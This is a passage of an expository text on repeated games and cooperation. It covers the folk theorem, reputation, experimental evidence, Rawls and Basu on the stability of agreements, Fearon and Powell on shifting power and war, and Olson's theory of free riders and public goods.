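So far the parties have met only once. Suppose now that after every round of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the two players will meet again with probability δ, called the continuation probability. They will play an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is five when δ is 0.8.

One way to use the future is permanent retaliation. A player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. If the other player does this, cooperating throughout is worth 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in all. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

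2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the minimum δ is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the difference between the cheater's payoff and the joint-defection payoff, which here is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1). The cheater gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the players expect at least one later round on average.

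The agreement is then self-enforcing, because each party does best by keeping it even without an outside enforcer. The threat is also credible, because once both parties are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

This does not mean that a self-interested player should cooperate, because the other player may not be using permanent retaliation. Suppose each player chooses between permanent retaliation and defecting in every round. At δ = 0.8, a player's expected total payoffs are:

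| | Other retaliates permanently | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliate permanently** | 10 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is an assurance game. A player who starts by cooperating gets 10 if the other does the same, compared with 7 for always defecting. If the other player always defects, the first gets 4 by starting with cooperation and 5 by always defecting. If the probability that the other player is the kind who starts by cooperating is x, the expected payoff is 10x + 4(1 − x) from cooperating and 7x + 5(1 − x) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if x is at least 1/4.

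At δ = 0.6, the four payoffs are 5, 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and x has to be at least 2/3. With these payoffs the required confidence is always (1 − δ)/δ:

| Continuation probability (δ) | Expected rounds | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/9 |

With repetition, defecting is therefore no longer always a player's best choice, but a player may still defect for fear that the other will. At δ = 0.5 cooperation is only just an equilibrium, and any doubt that the other player will cooperate is enough to make defecting better. At δ = 0.9 a player should cooperate even if it thinks the other will probably defect, because it risks losing 1 in the first round and might gain 8 over the whole game.

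### The folk theorem and its limits

Many other arrangements can enforce themselves. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the game used here, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting.

The arrangement need not be fair. Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, then Row defects in the third while Column cooperates, and the pattern repeats. Row averages 2.33 per round and Column 1.33. If Row will defect forever once Column defects, and δ is high enough, Column does better by continuing to cooperate, even in the rounds when Row defects.

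Everyone defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. Schaefer and Sohn therefore reject the repeated game as a reconstruction of Hobbes, because it predicts neither war nor peace. The philosopher Jean Hampton tried to explain war by supposing that some people are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn answer that Hobbes attributes war to reasonable fear rather than foolishness.

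A known last round removes the cooperative equilibrium. If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, defection in the tenth cannot be punished later, so both defect. Their choices in the ninth round then cannot affect what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. With a continuation probability, another round is always possible, so the players have no known last round to reason back from.

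Permanent retaliation also works badly when players make mistakes. If each player defects by accident in one round out of a hundred, the chance that fifty rounds pass without an accident is about 37%, and after the first one the two never cooperate again. *Tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, is more forgiving. But if two players use it and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 per round instead of 2. The injured player would do better to overlook the mistake whenever δ is above 1/2, so the threat to retaliate isn't fully credible.

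A player may also be unable to tell whether the other has cheated. Suppose that a breach is either discovered at once, which ends cooperation, or never discovered. The cheater still gains 1 immediately, but loses 1 in each later round only if the breach is discovered. At δ = 0.8 there are four later rounds on average, so cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery is at least 1/4. At δ = 0.6 there are only 1.5, so the chance has to be at least 2/3. The evidence is often ambiguous too. A merchant whose cargo arrives late cannot easily tell whether the cause was a lazy captain or a storm. If he dismisses captains for every late arrival, he will lose honest ones, but if he never does, lazy captains can always blame the weather.

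### Reputation among strangers

When people change partners, the victim of a breach may never meet the cheat again and so have no chance to retaliate. Reputation solves this if the cheat's later partners retaliate instead. Hobbes makes this kind of argument when he replies to the Foole that nobody would keep a known covenant-breaker as an ally.

The calculation is the same as for a hidden breach, except that δ is now the chance of dealing with anyone again, and strangers have to learn of the breach. A trader who expects four more deals will stay honest if there is at least a one-in-four chance that all his future partners will hear of a breach. Punishing him requires no sacrifice from them. If everyone expects a known cheat to defect from now on, each partner's best reply is to defect too, since that yields 1 instead of 0.

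These strangers need detailed information. They have to know who cheated, so a cheat who can easily change his name or move to another town has little to fear. They also have to know why somebody defected. If people shun everyone who has ever defected, a trader who defects against a known cheat will ruin his own reputation. Somebody also has to pass the news on, and a self-interested victim who will never meet the cheat again may see no reason to bother warning others.

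In a small group, cooperation can in theory survive even without such records, through what game theorists call contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, so the defection spreads until it gets back to the person who began it. This punishes mostly innocent people, and one accidental defection could end cooperation throughout the group. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that how far people can cooperate in larger populations depends on the structure of their interactions, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

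### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Economists have tested the theory of repeated games by having people play prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues, and the players know the probability. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) surveys these experiments and pools data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability (δ), including one-round games, where δ is zero. People kept the same partner throughout a game, could observe everything the partner did, and played at least seven games, which gave them time to learn.

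The effect of δ on cooperation grows as people gain experience. In 1978 the economists Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a single repeated game against a programmed opponent. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the pooled data that, with the same payoffs, the increase would be under 14 percentage points in a person's first game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth.

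They also grouped games by what the theory predicts and compared how often players cooperated in the first round. The last row of the table covers games in which cooperating is the better choice even for someone who thinks the other player is only 50% likely to cooperate. With the payoffs used above, this requires δ to be at least 2/3.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
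| Joint cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Joint cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperating pays at even odds | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Fewer than half of the people played a fifteenth game, so the last column is less comparable with the others. The clearest change is that people give up on cooperation where it cannot be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had found the same decline in their own experiment. The decline looks rather like Schaefer and Sohn's unravelling, except that people learned by playing instead of working it out in advance. But people would also behave like this if they discovered that defecting pays, so the decline is not good evidence that fear was the cause.

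Even when joint cooperation is an equilibrium, about half of people still defect. A better explanation of their choices is how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before it makes sense to do the same. In one set of games with δ = 0.875, the gain from cheating and the loss from cooperating alone were both small, so a player needed only about 5% confidence. In the first round of the seventh game, 86% of people cooperated. In another set with δ = 0.75, cooperating alone lost a player eight times as much as joint cooperation would have gained them, so the required confidence was 80%. Cooperation was very low in those games, even though it was an equilibrium.

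People also appear to revise their confidence with experience. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner, usually somebody else, if their last partner had begun by cooperating. If the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, the likelihood rose by another six points. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to settle into different habits, particularly if their initial confidence was close to the threshold.

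The evidence on known endings is more mixed. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same average length, and people cooperated more when the ending was random. Raising δ from zero to 0.75 made cooperation four times as common. However, in a group-contribution experiment that the survey also covers, people cooperated no more with a random ending than with a fixed one. A recurring pattern in fixed-length games is that people often cooperate in early rounds, contrary to the backward reasoning, and then stop almost completely in the last.

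Two results suggest that people cooperate in repeated games mostly because they want their partner to cooperate later, rather than out of kindness, which makes these experiments relevant to self-interested agents. People who gave away more money in a separate test were no more likely to cooperate in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, though they were more likely to cooperate in games where it could not. In another experiment, people could choose one action to take if the current round was the last and another if it was not. They cooperated less if it was the last.

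Most people's behaviour fits one of three simple strategies: always defecting, permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat. One experiment used δ = 0.75 and payoffs with the same proportions as 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperating was worthwhile if a player saw at least a one-third chance that the other would reciprocate. An estimated 40% of its 22 players used tit-for-tat, 21% used permanent retaliation and 30% always defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable connection between cooperation and risk aversion, patience, gender or personality where cooperation could be an equilibrium, so defectors would be hard to identify beforehand. Past behaviour is more informative, since people who cooperated in the first round they ever played were about 29 percentage points more likely to start later games by cooperating.

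## Why agreements lapse when the balance of power changes

The threat of permanent retaliation protects an agreement only while a return to conflict would hurt whoever broke it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, joint defection was worth 1 per round to each player, and cooperation could be an equilibrium if the continuation probability, δ, was at least 1/2. Suppose one player grows stronger, so that joint defection becomes worth 1.8 to that player while the other payoffs stay the same. By the same formula, δ must now be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.8), or about 0.83. Once joint defection is worth 2 or more to the stronger player, that player loses nothing when cooperation ends, so no δ is high enough, even if the weaker player has always kept the agreement.

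### Rawls's treaty

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls raises this difficulty about any political order that rests only on interests. He calls such an order a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators will write the treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it, but both states remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls's example is the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century, who both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might accept toleration while neither side could win, but a side that became dominant would no longer have a reason to tolerate the other.

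Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues that a settlement based on self-interest or group interest depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies", even though skilful constitutional design can moderate it.

Rawls instead wants "stability for the right reasons", which means that citizens support the basic terms of their society because they think those terms are just. In what he calls an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies each find grounds in their own beliefs for supporting the same political principles. A group that supports the principles in this way will not abandon them when it becomes strong enough to impose its own views. Rawls still expects people to begin with a modus vivendi and to acquire a sense of fairness by living under institutions that work.

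Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, doubts that moral support is much steadier than a balance of power. People may believe in the shared principles but believe more firmly in parts of their own religion. If their group then becomes dominant, they may decide that they are morally obliged to impose their faith on everyone else. Rawls thought such conflicts unlikely but admitted that they could happen. *When Public Reason Fails Us* points out that just citizens also face the assurance problem, since they want to treat others fairly only if they are reasonably sure of fair treatment in return.

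The American sociologist Talcott Parsons had made a broader claim about what he called "the Hobbesian problem of order" in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He argued that if people's ends are unrelated and they choose means only for their efficiency, they will often find force and fraud most efficient and end up in Hobbes's war. Most societies are not in such a war, so Parsons inferred that their members share norms that limit both what they want and how they pursue it. He thought Hobbes avoided this conclusion only by having people in the state of nature suddenly take a long view of their whole situation.

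Parsons's inference is hasty, since repeated dealings and reputation can also restrain people who share no norms. His claim is more plausible where those restraints fail, as when one party has become too strong to fear retaliation. But both he and Rawls rely on what the parties care about to keep agreements stable, which doesn't help anyone dealing with a party that values the agreement only as a means.

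### When the agreement itself moves power around

Basu (2021) replies to Rawls on behalf of purely prudent citizens. She thinks his comparison with a treaty confuses two kinds of power. A treaty does not regulate the rise and fall of states' military strength, but a democratic constitution grants political power and transfers it through elections. Citizens know this when they accept the constitution, so an ordinary change of government gives them no new reason to abandon it.

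Whether the losers of an election will accept the result depends on what they expect from later ones. Suppose being in office is worth 0.7 per period to a party and being out of office is worth 0.3. Let δ be 0.9, so that each period counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, and a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. A party that has just lost, but has an even chance of winning each later election, can expect 0.3 now and an average of 0.5 per period afterwards, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. Suppose a rebellion would give the party an even chance of taking everything for good, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of what there is to take. Rebellion is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so the party accepts its defeat.

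The losing party would accept defeat even if its chance of winning each election were only 28%. But if it were certain to lose every election, staying within the constitution would be worth only 3, and it would do better to rebel. So these prudent losers need a reasonable prospect of regaining power, though not equal power at every moment.

The party in office is harder to restrain, because it may control the army. If it loses an election and would have a 70% chance of staying on by force, doing so is worth 5.6, compared with 4.8 for leaving. Basu's answer relies on the rest of the citizens. She draws on the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, who give four conditions for a democratic agreement to enforce itself:

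- The agreement sets rules and limits on the government.
- Citizens think they are better off with the agreement than without it.
- They are willing to defend it against violations, including violations of other people's rights.
- They coordinate, so that each can expect the others to join in.

If citizens' resistance reduces the government's chance of staying in power by force from 70% to 50%, force is worth only 4 and the government does better to leave. Citizens have a selfish reason to resist on behalf of others, because people whose rights they fail to defend will not defend them later. They may therefore behave much like Rawls's fair-minded citizens, accepting short-term losses and respecting their opponents' interests, without caring about fairness as such.

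Part of Basu's conclusion follows from her definition, since a democracy counts as self-enforcing only if every important group always has sufficient reason to comply. She therefore shows that a democracy of prudent citizens can survive changes of power, but not that any particular one will. She also accepts that unforeseen events can make the agreement less valuable to citizens, and that they may not coordinate to save it. If one group permanently gains the means to win by force whatever the others do, the groups' situation becomes much more like that of Rawls's two states.

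### Why a declining side may fight now

Even between hostile states, a change in power is not an obvious reason for war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys lives and resources. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand, and he asks what prevents them from doing so.

Suppose first that power never changes. Two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period. Either can start a war, which permanently destroys a fifth of the pie and gives the winner the rest for good. If the stronger side would win with probability 0.9, fighting is worth an average of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period to it and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the weaker side. These add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 of the original pie, so any division that gives the stronger side between 0.72 and 0.92 is at least as good as war for both.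 Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that such a division always exists if fighting leaves less to divide and both sides know the odds.

Now suppose that the stronger side is in decline. It would win today with probability 0.9, but this chance will fall next period and stay at the lower level. With δ at 0.9, the whole series of pies is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 to the declining side. It will prefer peace only if the rising side can offer it more than that.

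The rising side can give up at most the whole pie in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will accept no less than it could get by fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.7, the rising side's chance becomes 0.3, and fighting would be worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per period to it. That leaves up to 0.76 per period for the declining side, a stream worth 7.6 when it starts next period and 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84 today. Peace can therefore be worth up to 1 + 6.84 = 7.84 to the declining side, more than the 7.2 it could get by fighting now, so peace holds.

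If the declining side's chance falls to 0.4 instead, the rising side will insist on at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period. The declining side can keep no more than 0.52 per period, which is worth 5.2 as of the next period and 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68 today. Peace is worth at most 1 + 4.68 = 5.68 to the declining side, so it does better to fight now.

War now is wasteful for both sides. The rising side would win with a probability of only 0.1, so its expected payoff is 0.8, while the declining side's is 7.2. If the rising side could bind itself to give the declining side 0.75 in every period, the rising side would get 2.5 and the declining side 7.5. But next period the rising side could get 4.8 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 2.5, and both sides know this today. The rising side is in the same position as the second party to one of Hobbes's covenants, because it receives peace now and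 promises to do its part later, when the other side can no longer force it to.

Powell expresses the general condition by comparing the shift in power with the surplus from peace. Let R be what the rising side can secure for itself by fighting now, R′ what it can secure from the next period on, D what the declining side can secure now, and B the value of all the pies together. Peace fails if:

δR′ − R > B − (R + D)

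In the example, B is 10, R is 0.8 and D is 7.2, so the surplus on the right-hand side is 2. If the declining side's chance falls to 0.7, R′ is 2.4 and the left-hand side is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.36, which is less than the surplus. If the chance falls to 0.4, R′ is 4.8 and the left-hand side is 0.9 × 4.8 − 0.8 = 3.52, which is more than the surplus can cover.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.9 to 0.4 happens in ten equal steps, the declining side can keep most of the pie for several periods, and peace can be worth about 8.28 to it. With five equal steps, peace is worth about 7.17, slightly less than the declining side would get by fighting now. More destructive wars make peace easier to keep. If fighting destroyed half the pie instead of a fifth, the declining side would get only 4.5 by fighting now, while peace would be worth up to 7.3 even with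 the sudden fall to 0.4.

These calculations follow Powell in letting the declining side make the offers, so that it keeps the whole surplus from peace. In Fearon's version the rising side makes the demands. From the second period on, it leaves the declining side with only what that side could get by fighting, which makes war much more likely:

| Declining side's chance of winning next period | Most that peace is worth to it if it makes the offers | Most that peace is worth to it if the rising side makes the demands |
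|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 9.28 | 7.48 |
| 0.8 | 8.56 | 6.76 |
| 0.7 | 7.84 | 6.04 |
| 0.6 | 7.12 | 5.32 |
| 0.4 | 5.68 | 3.88 |

Fighting now is worth 7.2 in every row. Peace survives if the declining side's chance of winning stays at or above about 0.61 when that side makes the offers, or about 0.86 when the rising side makes the demands. An institution that protects the declining side's share after it has lost its strength could therefore prevent some wars, provided the rising side can't ignore it.

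### What the declining side fears

In Fearon's model, each side knows the other's intentions, and both want to avoid the losses of war. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. The rival therefore cannot reassure it by proving that it does not want conquest.

Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and unsettle Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for not being attacked, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Scholars disagree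 about how often such fears are decisive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war.

Long civil wars are evidence that ignorance about the other side is not always what prevents a settlement. Powell cites Fearon's count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength and determination. If uncertainty were the only obstacle to a settlement, most of these wars should have ended sooner. Their length is consistent with the explanation that shifting power prolonged them, but does not prove it.

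A rising side can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own growth. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.62, peace can be worth about 7.26 to it, which is just enough to keep it from fighting. The rising side then gets about 2.74, compared with the 0.8 it would expect from a war now. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals matching gains, as an example of this. The declining side could also solve the problem by committing to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, because the rising side would then gain nothing from its added strength. But the declining side can't make this commitment either, because accepting worse terms will be the better choice when the time comes.

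An advantage in striking first can have the same effect as a predictable decline. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. If fighting destroys a fifth of the pie, attacking is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 per period to each side. Both would then need more than half the pie to accept peace, which is impossible. If the first attacker's chance were 0.6, each would need only 0.48 and an even split would work. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to attack first. Repeated dealings don't help when the first strike may be fatal, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts, though, that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same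 weapons until then.

A shift of power within one state can also ruin its agreement with another. Powell describes a state in which the faction in power takes most of the country's wealth and is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war. Suppose the faction takes 80% while in power and 20% while out of power, and its chance of staying in power is 0.4 in peacetime and 0.9 after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would destroy a tenth of what the two states are dividing. If the other state conceded everything, the faction could expect a share of only 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. War gives it 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.53, so it chooses war, even though the state as a whole would do better with a settlement. The two factions could avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares, but whichever held power later would have a reason to break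 that agreement.

### When the parties renegotiate

Most changes in power are too small or too slow to cause a war, and many don't require new terms. Take the two sides whose chances of winning are 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose they have agreed to give the weaker side 0.2 per period. The weaker side would get only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 by fighting, so it has no reason to fight. Its chance of winning can rise to 0.25 before fighting becomes as good as the agreement (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). If its chance rises to 0.3, it can credibly demand 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The stronger side will prefer to concede this, since it would then keep 0.76, but would get only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting.

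When both sides recognise that power has already shifted, they should therefore renegotiate. In this model, war results from a large shift that one side sees coming. Once the shift is complete, some division is again better than war for both sides, but by then the declining side may already have attacked.

Renegotiation can fail if the parties disagree about how far power has shifted. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan over Korea and Manchuria because it believed Japan was too weak to attack. Fearon explains that Japan had good private information about its own army but could not easily use that information in the negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe announcements alone, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained its plan.

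A concession may also make the other side stronger and lead to further demands. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was fear that he would use the islands to press for more. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell reports, the weaker side keeps giving way and the two never fight if each small concession shifts the odds only slightly. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Powell calculates that for war to occur, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pie that fighting destroys. When d is a fifth, the chance of winning must jump by at least 0.25, which few islands or passes could produce.

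### Lasting inequality

An agreement can be stable under a very unequal balance of power, as long as that balance doesn't change. If the stronger side always has a 0.9 chance of winning and the weaker side 0.1, the stronger side can take 0.92 of what they are dividing and leave 0.08, and neither can gain by going to war. The terms depend on what each side could get by fighting, so a weaker side with only a 0.01 chance of winning can do no better than accept 0.008.

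Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal, which gives everyone a reason to make peace with everyone else. If that assumption is false, his argument gives no reason to make covenants with people who pose no danger and have nothing to offer that one could not take. Hobbes recognized this problem in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, where he says that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. He also derives God's right to rule from irresistible power.

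Hume (1751), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, states this consequence more openly. He imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They could own property only as long as we allowed it. Hume holds that rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who follow them, and here they would be of no use to the stronger party. Agents who pursue only their own ends would not even treat the creatures gently, unless kindness were one of those ends.

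Hume applied this to animals and observed that Europeans had been tempted to treat the native peoples of the Americas the same way, though he did not think they were right to do so. People who believe another group is too weak to matter often stand to gain from believing it, and they may well be wrong.

Resentment also matters in Hume's example because a weak party that cannot win may still be able to do damage. If the stronger side is certain to win but would lose a fifth of the pie in the fighting, it would rather concede up to a fifth than fight. A weak party that cared only about its share could not exploit this, because it would get nothing by fighting and so would not carry out the threat, but one known to be angry enough to fight anyway could demand a share. Fearon gives a more calculating reason to fight a losing war, with Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. The weak party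 may gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, which is useful only if it survives.

An agreement can also make its weaker party even weaker. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, describes an imaginary country, Haplessburg, that joins a modus vivendi because it needs natural resources and protection from attack. Over time it becomes too dependent on the others to leave, even if the arrangement no longer serves its interests. McKittrick-Sweitzer considers this arrangement unstable because a country in Haplessburg's position may go to war to escape it, or stronger members may attack first.

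War is more likely before the country becomes dependent than afterwards. Suppose Haplessburg could win a war today with probability 0.3 but will have no chance from the next period on. Using the earlier figures, fighting now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 to it. If the stronger side will set the terms later, Haplessburg can expect at most 1 from peace, all of it in the current period, so it should fight now. If it waits, or notices its decline too late, fighting will be worth nothing and it will accept whatever terms the others offer.

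## The free-rider problem: why groups provide too little of what all of them want

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows what the other is thinking and sees that the project will end if he fails to do his part. A thousand owners can hardly agree on a plan or carry it out, and each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

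Suppose that draining the small meadow takes ten days' work and is worth eight days' work to each of the two neighbours. If they split the work, each works five days and gains the equivalent of three. If one backs out, the other will not do ten days' work for a benefit worth eight, so the meadow stays wet and both lose that gain. Suppose instead that a larger meadow has a thousand owners, each of whom would have to work five days for the same benefit. If one of them stays at home, the rest leave a thousandth of the meadow undrained. He loses a benefit worth 0.008 of a day's work and saves five days' work. Everyone else can make the same calculation, and if they all stay at home, each loses the three days' gain.

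Hume attributes such failures partly to shortsightedness, since people prefer what is near to what is remote. But even with perfect foresight, the owner would gain by staying at home.

### What makes a good public

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a *public good* as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from its other members once any member has it. Whether a good is public depends on the group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who can see it only by buying a ticket for the stands. A tariff is a public good for the industry it protects, though it harms that industry's customers. A *free rider* is someone who benefits from a jointly produced good without contributing to it.

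A good is *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less benefit for others. The light from a lighthouse is not rival, because it guides a second ship as well as the first. Fish in the open sea are rival, since every fish one boat catches is lost to the others, but nobody can easily keep boats out. A theatre with empty seats can turn people away, although one more spectator would take nothing from the rest.

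The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions under which members of a group have reason not to contribute:

- Each member's benefit depends mainly on how much the others contribute.
- Contributing is likely to cost a member more than it brings that member.
- One member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

Free-riding can arise even when the good itself is not public. Doctors could refuse to treat patients who have not paid, but if treatment is free and funded by taxes, people still have a reason to evade the tax.

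Contributing can also mean holding back from using a shared resource. After the Second World War, seventeen countries with an interest in whaling had a commission that set limits on their catches but could not enforce them. In the 1950s and 1960s, whalers brought blue and fin whales close to extinction, and by 1968 only Japan and the Soviet Union were still in the industry. The political scientist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* (1987), describes this case but warns that a single owner might have killed the whales too. If a stock of whales grows by 5% a year and money in the bank earns 10%, an owner who cares only about profit may do best to sell every whale now. Sharing a resource does not always ruin it, either. Taylor notes that Europe's common pastures generally stayed in good condition for hundreds of years, though he doubts that they were open to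 everyone.

### A game with tokens

Suppose three players have 5 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they gave anything. Economists call this a linear public goods game, because every token in the pool adds the same amount. Each token becomes 1.5 tokens, of which the giver gets back only 0.5. A player who either gives or keeps everything faces these payoffs:

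| What the other two do | Give all 5 | Keep all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| One gives 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Neither gives | 2.5 | 5 |

Keeping the tokens is better by 2.5 in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. But each player ends up with only 5 if all three keep their tokens, compared with 7.5 if all three give them. The game is therefore a three-player prisoner's dilemma. If one player keeps his tokens while the others give theirs, he gets 10 and they get 5 each, the same as if nobody had given.

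With five players, each token given still becomes 1.5, but its giver gets back only 0.3. Each player still gets 7.5 if all give and 5 if none do. A lone free rider gets 11 and the four givers get 6 each. A player gains 3.5 by keeping all 5 tokens, compared with 2.5 in the group of three.

Taylor reports a general condition from the political scientist Russell Hardin, that a self-interested player in this kind of game gains by giving only if the multiplier is larger than the number of players. With a multiplier of 4, three players would all give (each token returns 1.33), but five would not (each returns 0.8). With a multiplier of 1.5, even two players would keep their tokens. Hume's neighbours are not playing this game, because each knows that the meadow will stay wet unless he helps.

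### Olson's theory of groups

Olson argued that members of a large group will not necessarily act together to further a common interest, even if they are rational and agree completely about what they want and how to get it. Many social scientists had assumed that they would, much as individuals further their own interests.

He compares a member's share of the benefit with the cost. Suppose three landowners need a sea wall. One owns half the land and the other two own a quarter each. Each layer costs 28. The first layer is worth 100 to the three together, the second 90, the third 80, and so on. As a group they should build eight layers, because the eighth is worth 30 and the ninth only 20. The large owner gets half the benefit, so the fifth layer is worth 30 to him and the sixth only 25. Acting alone, he would build five. The small owners would each get only 25 from the first layer, so neither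 would build anything alone.

The five layers are worth 400 in total and cost 140. The large owner gets 200 and pays for everything, which leaves him 60. Each small owner gets 100 and pays nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he means only that the costs are out of proportion to the benefits.

If the three shared the cost in proportion to their land, they would all want eight layers, and their total net benefit would rise from 260 to 296. But each small owner would net 74 instead of 100, so would do better to refuse. The large owner could threaten to build a lower wall unless they paid. Olson doubts that such threats work, because the large owner would lose more than anyone else by carrying them out.

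Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances in a 1966 article, *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. A NATO member that deters an attack on the alliance also protects the other members. Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. This fits the theory, but the United States also had commitments outside Europe that gave it reasons to keep large forces. Under the theory, small members may still pay something. Olson notes that a member that has already spent heavily values its remaining money more, while the others, having received the good for free, have more money left to spend on it.

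Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain enough from the good to provide some of it alone, as the large landowner does. A hegemon, a member much stronger than all the others, can be in this position. If four owners had equal shares of the same land, none would build even the first layer alone. They would be an *intermediate* group, in which no member would provide the good alone, but members notice whether others contribute and may reach an agreement. A *latent* group has so many members that none is noticeably affected by whether any other contributes.

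Olson argues that larger groups do worse because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and one member or a few are less likely to gain enough to bear the whole cost. Larger groups also have to spend more on finding their members, bargaining with them and running an organisation before they provide anything. He gives the example of large meetings, where everyone would like a sound decision and an early finish, but few people study the papers or give up their favourite topic, since one person's effort makes so little difference.

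### Rewards that only contributors get

Olson concludes that a latent group will provide a public good only if its members have a *selective incentive*, a separate reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual member contributed. For example, trade unions seek higher wages for all the workers they represent, but many have also offered sickness and unemployment benefits only to members, or got employers to hire only members. In the five-player token game, a private reward of slightly more than 3.5 would be enough to make someone give all 5 tokens.

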